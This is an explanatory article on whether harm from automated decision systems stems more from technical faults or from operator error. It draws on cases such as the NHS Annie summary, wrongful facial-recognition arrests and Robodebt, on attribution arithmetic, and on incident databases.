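# Operator error and technical faults as causes of harm from automated decision systems

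## What counts as operator error and what counts as a technical fault

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or gives staff a score, flag, match or recommendation to help them decide. Welfare agencies, police forces, immigration offices, hospitals and insurers use such systems. The output is whatever the software produces for a given case. The operator is the person in the organisation who uses or reviews that output, such as a caseworker, officer, judge or clinician. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the rules for its operators.

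Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported a case from London in which an operator let a wrong output through. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. His general practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that drafts summaries of incoming medical documents. An Annie summary in his file listed Type 2 diabetes, medications with doses, and a likely case of angina. He had actually gone to hospital around that time with tonsillitis. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

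Staff had to review every summary before filing it, and the reviewer noticed the mistakes in this one. Matthew Noble, a spokesperson for the National Health Service (NHS), said the reviewer was distracted while working on a corrected version and accidentally saved the original. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

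Each of them has a point. The harm required both the invented summary and the failure to catch it, so anyone who attributes all of the harm to each cause in turn counts it twice. The same disagreement can arise wherever organisations use these systems. Do faulty outputs cause more of the harm, or do the people who use them? Where people rarely challenge an output, why don't they?

### Where the operator stands

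How much an operator can get wrong depends on where the deployer has put them. Three arrangements are common.

Some systems make decisions on their own. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the episode and adds that Ofqual set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The paper was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions.

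In other systems, a person approves each output or considers it before making a decision. The practice that used Annie worked this way, as did Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the tool. EDPS interprets this as deference to the machine. Frequent agreement alone does not prove deference, because the record is the same whether an officer weighs good advice and accepts it or follows it without thinking.

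If the officer's approval adds nothing, the system is in effect deciding alone, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a category for decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, takes this to mean decisions without meaningful human intervention. Under that interpretation, a decision can fall into the category even if an officer signed it.

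In the remaining arrangement, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. When an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept her from acting in time. They also criticised Uber for a design that did not do enough to keep the driver watching the road.

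Research on these failures began with aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where designers had automated routine control and kept people to step in when the machines failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation leaves people the task of monitoring, which they do badly, and this argument is still central to the field.

Bainbridge pointed to experiments on vigilance, which had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Operators face this problem when they monitor a system that seldom fails. Making them keep a log is the classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task". A computer that can apply fully specified rules does so faster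 than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the deployer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose answer should be accepted when the two differ.

She was writing mainly about process plants, and not all of her argument applies to office work. A caseworker with a benefit file does not have to take over the controls within seconds, and can often phone the claimant or ask for a payslip. Her point about attention applies well enough, though, because someone who has approved several hundred correct matches in a row is in much the same position as the plant operator filling in the log.

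### Faulty outputs and faulty use

A technical fault is a wrong output caused by the data, the model, a rule, the code or the hardware. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect recommendations in a number of cases. EDPS singles out rare cancers and atypical patients, which the program's training had not prepared it for. These errors were technical faults whether or not an oncologist caught them. IBM relied on oncologists to catch them, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to dispute a recommendation.

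A diagnosis or a face match can be checked against a fact, but it is harder to say when a risk score is wrong. If HART puts a man in the high-risk group and he never reoffends, the score may still have been sound, because some people in any high-risk group do not reoffend. Only the results of many cases can show that a tool rates people too high.

Operator error is a failure in using or reviewing a system's output. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, have admitted to such an error. Investigators in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake identity card through facial recognition software, which returned Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee, as a possible lead in a bank fraud case. Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance images of the suspect, their police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided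 arrest* (2026). Even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who was not necessarily the person who carried it into the bank. Lipps spent more than five months in custody before her release in December 2025.

On that account, operator error can do serious harm without a technical fault. The term also covers the opposite mistake, when an operator rejects a correct output.

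### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for these failures dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley, who worked at the Catholic University of America and at the engineering firm Honeywell, divided people's dealings with automation into four:

- *Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.
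- *Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation.
- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machine.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) reviewed the research for the US Army in *A Framework of Automation Use* and noted that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

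Disuse can be a sensible reaction to bad alarms. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to false alarms, and observed that people who set alarms often ignore the base rate, meaning how common the condition is. Suppose that 1 benefit claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a system flags 99% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, it will flag 99 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, or about fifty false flags for every true one. A caseworker who learns to dismiss the flags has good reason to, but will also dismiss some of the 99 true ones.

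The word "misuse" has a different meaning outside this literature. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes people misusing AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, which it classes as malicious use, separate from malfunctions. Incident databases also use "misuse" for deliberate wrongdoing. Operator error involves misuse only in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, for which "over-reliance" is the clearer term.

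Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, or accepting any output without the check the situation calls for. An operator who skips that check is over-relying on the output even if it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. People can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time, reducing workload or avoiding risk. Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants, is therefore only one possible reason why staff accept outputs they should have questioned.

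An operator who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a false match. An error of omission happens when the operator misses a problem that the system did not flag. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Most omissions in office work are much less visible than a shipwreck. A child at risk whom a screening tool passed over may never become a case, whereas a wrongful arrest has a victim who can complain and a file that someone can reopen. Records of harm therefore probably understate errors of omission.

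Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject or ignore outputs that are better than one's own judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues list overconfidence, memories of past machine errors and discomfort with automation among its possible causes. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Whether an override, a decision that departs from the output, is a sign of aversion depends on whether the person or the system was right. An experimenter can fix the correct answer in advance, but someone reading an office file often cannot tell what it was.

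### The deployer's choices

Abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's scheme, points to causes that belong to neither the machine nor the operator. The deployer decides what the system is for, where to set the threshold for a flag, how many people review the outputs, how long they have, and what happens to someone who overrides the system. In the benefit-fraud example, the software works as designed and the caseworker responds reasonably, but the threshold the deployer set causes the harm.

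Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each would get. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category. However, EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. If an adviser in such an office left a wrong category in place, it would be odd to call that operator error, given the staffing and rules they worked under.

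EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, states that effective oversight requires an operator who has a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A deployer has a large say in the first three and also influences the operator's intentions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by matching income records, performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) wrote more generally that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed and implemented in practice".

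The same events can support claims against both the operator and the deployer. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps's lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective sought an arrest warrant without a thorough investigation and that the police department failed to train or supervise its officers in the use of facial recognition. The city denies the allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported. The police chief's response in March 2026 addressed the deployer's role, with training for investigators and a temporary ban on using other departments' facial recognition.

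Some researchers distrust the label "human error" altogether. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability, since few of the usual safety measures would work without people who adapt. The objection matters for error counts because nobody files a report when a reviewer corrects a false summary, which leaves mostly failed checks on record.

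Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that designers' errors could be a major source of operating problems, but that the people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. She explained that some types of error may come to light more readily than others, and that people may disagree about where an error came from.

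## How a wrong output and a failed check combine to cause harm

Suppose a system produces outputs for 10,000 cases and an operator reviews every one. A case can end wrongly because the output was wrong and the operator let it through, or because the output was right and the operator changed it. Three numbers determine how often this happens. Call the share of outputs that are wrong e, the share of those that the operator corrects c, and the share of right outputs that the operator wrongly changes w. Then:

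wrong outcomes = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose, for illustration, that a system decides 10,000 cases and an operator reviews them all. The system's error rate (e) is 5%, the operator corrects 20% of the wrong outputs (c), and the operator wrongly changes 1% of the right ones (w). The system gets 500 cases wrong. The operator corrects 100 of these and misses 400, then spoils 95 of the 9,500 right outputs, which makes 495 wrong outcomes. Without review there would have been 500, so reviewing all 10,000 cases reduces the number of wrong outcomes by five.

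If the system never erred, the operator would still turn 1% of 10,000 right outputs into wrong outcomes, leaving 100. Removing technical faults alone would therefore prevent 395 of the 495 wrong outcomes, which gives those faults an attributable share of about 80%. If the system still erred but the operator corrected every wrong output and left every right one alone, there would be no wrong outcomes, so operator error has an attributable share of 100%. The two shares add up to about 180%.

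The arithmetic is sound because the harm in 400 of the cases needed both a wrong output and a missed correction, so those cases count towards both shares. Removing the faults would prevent harm in only 395 of them, because the operator would spoil five of the newly correct outputs. Dividing the 400 equally between the two causes would be arbitrary, since neither would have done the harm alone.

The figure of 100% also depends on comparing the operator with one who makes no mistakes, and no such operator exists. An operator who caught 60% of the wrong outputs and still spoiled 1% of the right ones would leave 295 wrong outcomes. The actual operator's share is about 40% when compared with that operator, and slightly below zero when compared with having no operator. Anyone who gives a percentage for operator error therefore needs to say what they are comparing the operator with.

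| Change to the example | Wrong outcomes | Reduction from 495 |
|---|---|---|
| No technical faults | 100 | 80% |
| Perfect operator | 0 | 100% |
| Operator catches 60% of wrong outputs | 295 | 40% |
| Half as many wrong outputs | 298 | 40% |
| Both of the last two changes | 198 | 60% |

The last three rows are the useful ones for a deployer deciding where to spend money. Halving the faults or tripling the catch rate cuts the total by almost the same amount. Doing both cuts it by 60% rather than 80%, because some of the errors the better operator would have caught no longer arise.

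Review does more good than harm only when the operator corrects more cases than they spoil, that is, when ec is larger than (1 − e)w. In the example, the operator has to catch 19% of the wrong outputs to break even, and barely does. If the agency then improved the system so that only 1% of its outputs were wrong, the same operator would miss 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and spoil 99 right ones. That would leave 179 wrong outcomes, compared with 100 if there were no review. The operator would now have to catch 99% of the wrong outputs to break even.

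Real operators' habits probably do not stay fixed like this. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that people check less carefully when faults become rare, so c would fall as the system improved. Operators might also override fewer correct outputs. c has to be estimated from the mistakes the system actually makes, since a false face match close enough for the software to accept may well convince an officer too.

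### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, because most diseases have several causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something without which, if other conditions were fixed, the case would have occurred later or not at all. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. In their example, a light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as a switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it acts last. In the false diabetes diagnosis, the invented summary and the reviewer's slip in saving it were both component causes of the letter.

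Their worked example uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 12 among those who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Among people who do both, smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). As the number of component causes grows, the sum of their shares "has no upper limit".

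Experts have wrongly assumed that the shares of harm due to different causes cannot add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health estimated that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that too little was left over for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, since the same cancer can count under several causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference about breast cancer, in which people took the major risk factors' share of about 25% to mean that the other 75% was not understood. A software vendor would make the same mistake by arguing that because staff account for 80% of an agency's wrong decisions, the software can account for no more than 20%.

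The cause that stands out also depends on what varies among the cases compared. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens whose shanks turn yellow only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees one strain turn yellow and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain but gives the birds different feeds, concludes that it comes from diet. Similarly, an auditor who compares caseworkers using identical software will find that results depend on the caseworker, while an engineer who tries two versions of the software on the same staff will find that results depend on the software, and they can both be right.

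### Conditions set in advance

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in many layers line up. With two layers, the system and its reviewer, the chance that the holes line up is e(1 − c), the first term of the formula.

Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers, sometimes made years before. These decisions can create time pressure and understaffing, which provoke errors, or leave lasting weaknesses such as unreliable alarms. He wrote that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions, but gave no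 count to support this.

A deployer can affect both terms of the formula. Allowing two minutes per case instead of ten is likely to lower c, buying a poorly tested model is likely to raise e, and one budget cut might lead to both. Much of the harm would then be attributable to the deployer as well, and an inquiry that considered only the system and the operator would miss this.

### From a wrong output to an injury

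The formula counts wrong outcomes, and these do not all hurt someone. Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, follow healthcare AI further, along a pathway with five stages. At each stage they propose a "gate", or set of checks:

1. *Upstream vulnerability.* Something is wrong with the data, the design or the quantity the system is meant to predict. One health algorithm used spending as a proxy for need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. The first gate is to validate the target, data and measurements.
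2. *AI behaviour.* The system misclassifies a case, omits something or makes an unsafe recommendation. The deployer should test it under local conditions and decide when it must abstain.
3. *Human-workflow mediation.* Staff accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output. Before relying on them, the deployer should test how they respond to incorrect advice and settle whose job it is to check.
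4. *Decision or system effect.* The response changes a test, treatment, referral or use of resources. Someone needs to ask whether the services that receive the extra work can absorb it.
5. *Downstream harm.* The patient suffers an injury or delay, for example, or loses fair access to care. Staff should report such incidents in enough detail for others to learn from them.

A reviewer can stop a false positive at the third stage, but if the reviewer misses it, it can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. An error that gets past staff does not always injure anyone, which is why Sebin and Sebin separate patient outcomes from the harmful recommendations that reached final records in Kenyan clinics.

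Harm can also begin with a correct output. If a hospital sets a low threshold to find more cases, the extra referrals may exceed what specialists can handle, and everyone waits longer. The formula would still give no wrong outcomes if every flag were right and every clinician responded properly.

Sebin and Sebin caution that real events may skip stages, branch or repeat. They also selected their evidence to illustrate the pathway, and nobody has yet tested their set of controls prospectively. The pathway is most useful for asking where someone could have stopped a particular harm. It cannot give the values of e and c or show how often harm occurs.

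### The last event in the chain

Figures for human error may measure something other than cause. People still quote one such figure from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally assigned one "critical reason" to each. After the results were weighted to represent the whole country, the critical reason was assigned to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and was unknown in 2%.

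The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in the chain. NHTSA warned in the same document that it should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. The percentages add up to 100 because each crash normally got one reason, but attributable shares would not have to add up to 100. The researchers also did not inspect the vehicles in detail. They mostly looked at tyres, brakes and other parts visible from outside, so they could easily have missed internal faults.

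People who later cited the number left out most of these cautions. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, NHTSA's own website stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", in a passage on the safety potential of automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, called this use of the statistic dangerous. In an interview for Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she explained that her agency looks at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the road user. A resident who wrote to Maine's legislature cited the 94% and the 2%, which came from a survey that had not properly inspected the vehicles, while arguing that no data showed vehicle safety inspections make roads safer.

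Classifying harms by their last event would work even worse where a person approves every output, because the approval always comes last and every wrong decision would count as human error. If the deployer dismissed the reviewers and let the software decide, the same faults would all count as technical. An NHS spokesperson's description of the false diabetes record as "human error" is accurate about the last step, but it doesn't show how often the tool invents a diagnosis.

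The label "technical fault" can mislead in the same way when software takes the last action before the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) considers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing the web or making purchases. An agent's misunderstanding may come immediately before the harm, but the paper traces that misunderstanding to how developers trained the agent and what tools and information it had.

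Investigators can report an operator's error and also find fault with how the system is regulated. In March 2026 the NTSB found that over-reliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that three people died when the cars hit stopped vehicles. Homendy said that drivers using such systems are much more likely to be looking at a phone or a dashboard screen. The investigators also criticised federal oversight, including the lack of any requirement for these systems to record data during a crash.

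### Who gets the blame

People often blame the person nearest to an accident, even if that person controlled little of what happened. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,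 but they were working with misleading instruments and under managers who had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish found that a typical American news report blamed the blocked sensors and the pilots' confusion, and mentioned what Airbus knew only in its second half.

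She also discusses the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving.

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. In a counterexample she gives herself, software errors in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 led to massive overdoses in the 1980s, and blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had established the fault. She suggests that misplaced blame is most likely just after a highly publicised accident. That is a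 reason to give early official statements about "human error" less weight than a later investigation.

Even so, some operators are negligent. Elish writes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to operators and seldom to designers. Reason thought that blaming individuals was emotionally satisfying and convenient for managers, but he still described some unsafe acts as egregious. He cited a study of aircraft maintenance that judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless, but not the rest. He wanted organisations to agree on which acts deserve blame, since staff who expect unfair blame are unlikely to report their mistakes.

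Reason also observed that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, so comparing reviewers can help separate individual error from the effects of working conditions. If one reviewer catches 20% of wrong outputs while colleagues with the same caseload, training and software catch 60%, the problem may lie with that reviewer. If everyone catches about 20%, the deployer should examine the working conditions, because a replacement would probably do no better. The comparison requires records of which outputs were wrong, including those nobody caught at the time.

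## Counts of reported incidents

Researchers have tried to find out whether technical faults or operator errors do more harm by collecting large numbers of incidents and counting the causes. They have used news stories about AI and safety reports from hospitals and device manufacturers. In the medical reports alone, the share they attribute to people ranges from 4% to 64%. Much of that range comes from differences in which incidents each collection included and how coders classified cases where a person had acted on a wrong output.

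### News stories about AI

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of cases in which an AI system played a part in harm or a near miss. Anyone can submit a news story, and editors decide what goes in. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the collection to study how such harm comes about. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and distinguishes six mechanisms. Somebody intends harm in the first three, and nobody does in the rest:

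- *Harm by design*: the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images.
- *AI misuse*: a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends, for instance by getting a chatbot to write malware.
- *Attacks on AI systems*: an outsider interferes with a system, often to get round its safeguards.
- *AI failures*: the system makes an error, malfunctions, deteriorates or produces biased outputs.
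- *Failures of human oversight*: the person working with the system does not notice or overrule a bad output.
- *Integration harm*: the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where the deployer put it.

In one example of integration harm, Chicago's police installed a system that detects gunfire, which led to about 70 callouts a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had phoned for help.

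Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth. Those incidents were not a random selection, so Hoffmann then coded 200 chosen at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of these, far more than failures of human oversight or any other mechanism. An incident could have several codes, so the counts add up to more than 200. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

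At first sight, this is good evidence that technical faults cause more harm than operator error. Some AI failures did have little to do with an operator. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities, and errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong results for more than 19% of them. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

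In other cases, though, harm occurred after a person accepted the software's bad output. Hoffmann counts at least eleven wrongful arrests after false face matches as AI failures, although police officers acted on the matches. Hoffmann also counts COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as an AI failure. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Judges used the scores as guidance, and one admitted giving a harsher sentence partly because of a score. Yet Hoffmann puts a similar case, a voice recognition system that wrongly implicated people in cheating on English tests, under failures of human oversight, because staff had confirmed so many of its flags.

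Recoding the wrongful arrests alone would not change the total much. They make up eleven of the roughly 1,200 incidents in the database, so a random sample of 200 would include about two. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems matter more, because the database has dozens of them and Hoffmann mentions such crashes under both AI failures and failures of oversight. Comparing the two causes properly would require knowing how many of the 89 incidents also involved an operator who could realistically have prevented the harm.

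The oversight category has the opposite problem, since it includes people who had little chance of doing better. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the car's autopilot handed control back less than a second before impact. Hoffmann also describes NarxCare, a tool that gives doctors a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Many US states require doctors to consult the prescription data behind it, and some let police see those data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medication. It is fair to call this a failure of oversight, but the doctors' carelessness is hardly the main cause.

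News stories seldom contain enough information to distinguish operator error from a technical fault. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database, and they accept the criticism that media reports generally lack the technical detail that would show what went wrong. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting public responses from developers and deployers, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. A journalist can often establish that a face match was wrong, but it is much harder to find out how long the officer looked at it or what instructions the department had given. This probably makes "AI failure" the easier code to apply.

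### Why "human" causes are rising

A second count of the same incidents seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the proportion of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI has risen every year since 2021. The proportion attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen over the same period.

The MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is to generate deepfake videos. An earlier edition of its tracker attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, more than a quarter of the entire database. A criminal who fakes a celebrity's face to sell a bogus investment counts as a human cause, but is not an operator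 who failed to check an output, so these counts do not mean that operators are getting worse.

The falling share of incidents attributed to lack of capability does not show that systems have become more reliable. If faults kept causing 100 incidents a year while scams rose from 50 to 300, the share caused by faults would drop from two-thirds to a quarter.

The AI Incident Database's breakdown by main cause, which uses MIT's categories, lists 699 incidents under AI, 281 (28%) under humans and 8 under neither. But the human category covers poor choices of training data and malicious design as well as improper use. A developer who picks bad data and a fraudster who builds a scam tool would be counted alongside a caseworker who misreads a score, though only the caseworker has made an operator error.

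Another pair of MIT figures, easily confused with these counts, covers risks that people had written about. In 2024, as MIT Sloan reported, the group attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) drew these risks from published frameworks, so a danger that has never harmed anyone can appear in the database, and a frequently discussed one can appear many times. A later revision of the paper, with 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, put the shares at 41% for AI and 39% for humans. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 2 as the team added frameworks, regardless of any change in actual harm. Over-reliance and unsafe use accounted for 4% of the risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

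Unlike the repository, the tracker covers incidents that people reported as real, but it relies on a language model to classify them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how well this works. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of the harm.

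The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer for each rating. On questions of cause, all eight language models in the test matched the joint answers more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other. Either reviewer could have done the same, because where they had differed, the joint answer would usually have been one of their original answers. If two experts with identical instructions disagree this much about how serious an incident was, a difference of a few percentage points between causes means little.

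### Faults and use errors in medical devices

Medicine allows a more direct comparison, partly because the law requires some reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs MAUDE, a database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

Researchers found 266 events in MAUDE, from January 2015 to October 2021, that involved devices using machine learning. They separated device problems from problems with how people had used the device, and also recorded whether a patient came to harm:

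| Type of problem | Events | Events with harm | Proportion with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

A reported use problem was about four times as likely to involve harm as a reported device problem (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Device problems still accounted for 33 of the 43 recorded harms (77%) because they were reported much more often.

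Both numbers are less reliable than they look because the coders gave each event only one category, based on either the root cause the reporter had identified or the most significant factor. As with the "critical reason" in the American crash survey, this forces the shares to add up to 100%.

Most of the device problems also did not involve a wrong output. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, and its typical faults were mechanical, such as a scan that stopped halfway or a scanner arm that moved by itself. Across all the devices, 203 events involved a failure to capture any data. Algorithm errors were the main problem in only 25 events, and in another 15 the device had captured poor data, such as an image with part missing. A technical fault could therefore have produced a wrong output in about 40 events, compared with 18 use problems. That ratio is roughly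 two to one, whereas the full count gives almost fourteen to one.

The mammography machine also accounts for most of the harms, 26 of the 43. These include 19 patients who had extra X-rays, usually because a faulty scan had to be repeated. Judging by the descriptions, eight to ten of the 17 harms involving other devices were use problems. The 77% therefore depends heavily on one product, and without it the two causes are about equally common. Seventeen cases are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

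The reporting rules probably explain part of the relative risk. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could contribute to an injury, even if nobody was hurt. If a clinician enters the wrong setting and notices in time, the device has not malfunctioned, and there may be nothing to report. Harmless faults are therefore more likely to enter the database than harmless mistakes, which would make use problems look more dangerous than they are.

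Few of the 18 use problems resemble cases in which a caseworker or officer accepts a wrong output. Eleven involved mistakes in operating the device, such as incorrect settings or a badly positioned patient. In one, someone planning radiotherapy from home, apparently on a laptop with a small screen, accidentally moved the target area with a click. The plan later passed review with the change unnoticed, so the patient received one treatment to the wrong area.

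The other seven involved uses that the instructions did not allow. In five of them, people checked themselves with a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor showed a normal heart rhythm, which can occur during a heart attack, and it could not detect heart attacks. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error. One of the five people had a completely blocked artery and delayed seeking help because of the reading. This patient was frightened and had none of an operator's training or authority, and a clearer message on the screen might have helped more than the warning in the instructions.

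If a doctor accepted a wrong measurement from one of these devices, the event would probably appear under algorithm error, assuming anyone reported it. This makes the database a poor source of evidence on over-reliance, though it is a reasonable one for device faults.

The choice of devices also affects the result. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* matched a different list of AI devices to the same FDA database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The vast majority came from two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for home use. The study that counted 266 events excluded glucose meters because it found no evidence that they used machine learning. The typical incident therefore involves a mammography machine, a microbe analyser or a glucose meter, depending on which devices count as AI.

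### Who files the report

Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports on the 266 events. Manufacturers and hospital staff see different parts of an incident, so the share of events attributed to human causes may depend on who is reporting.

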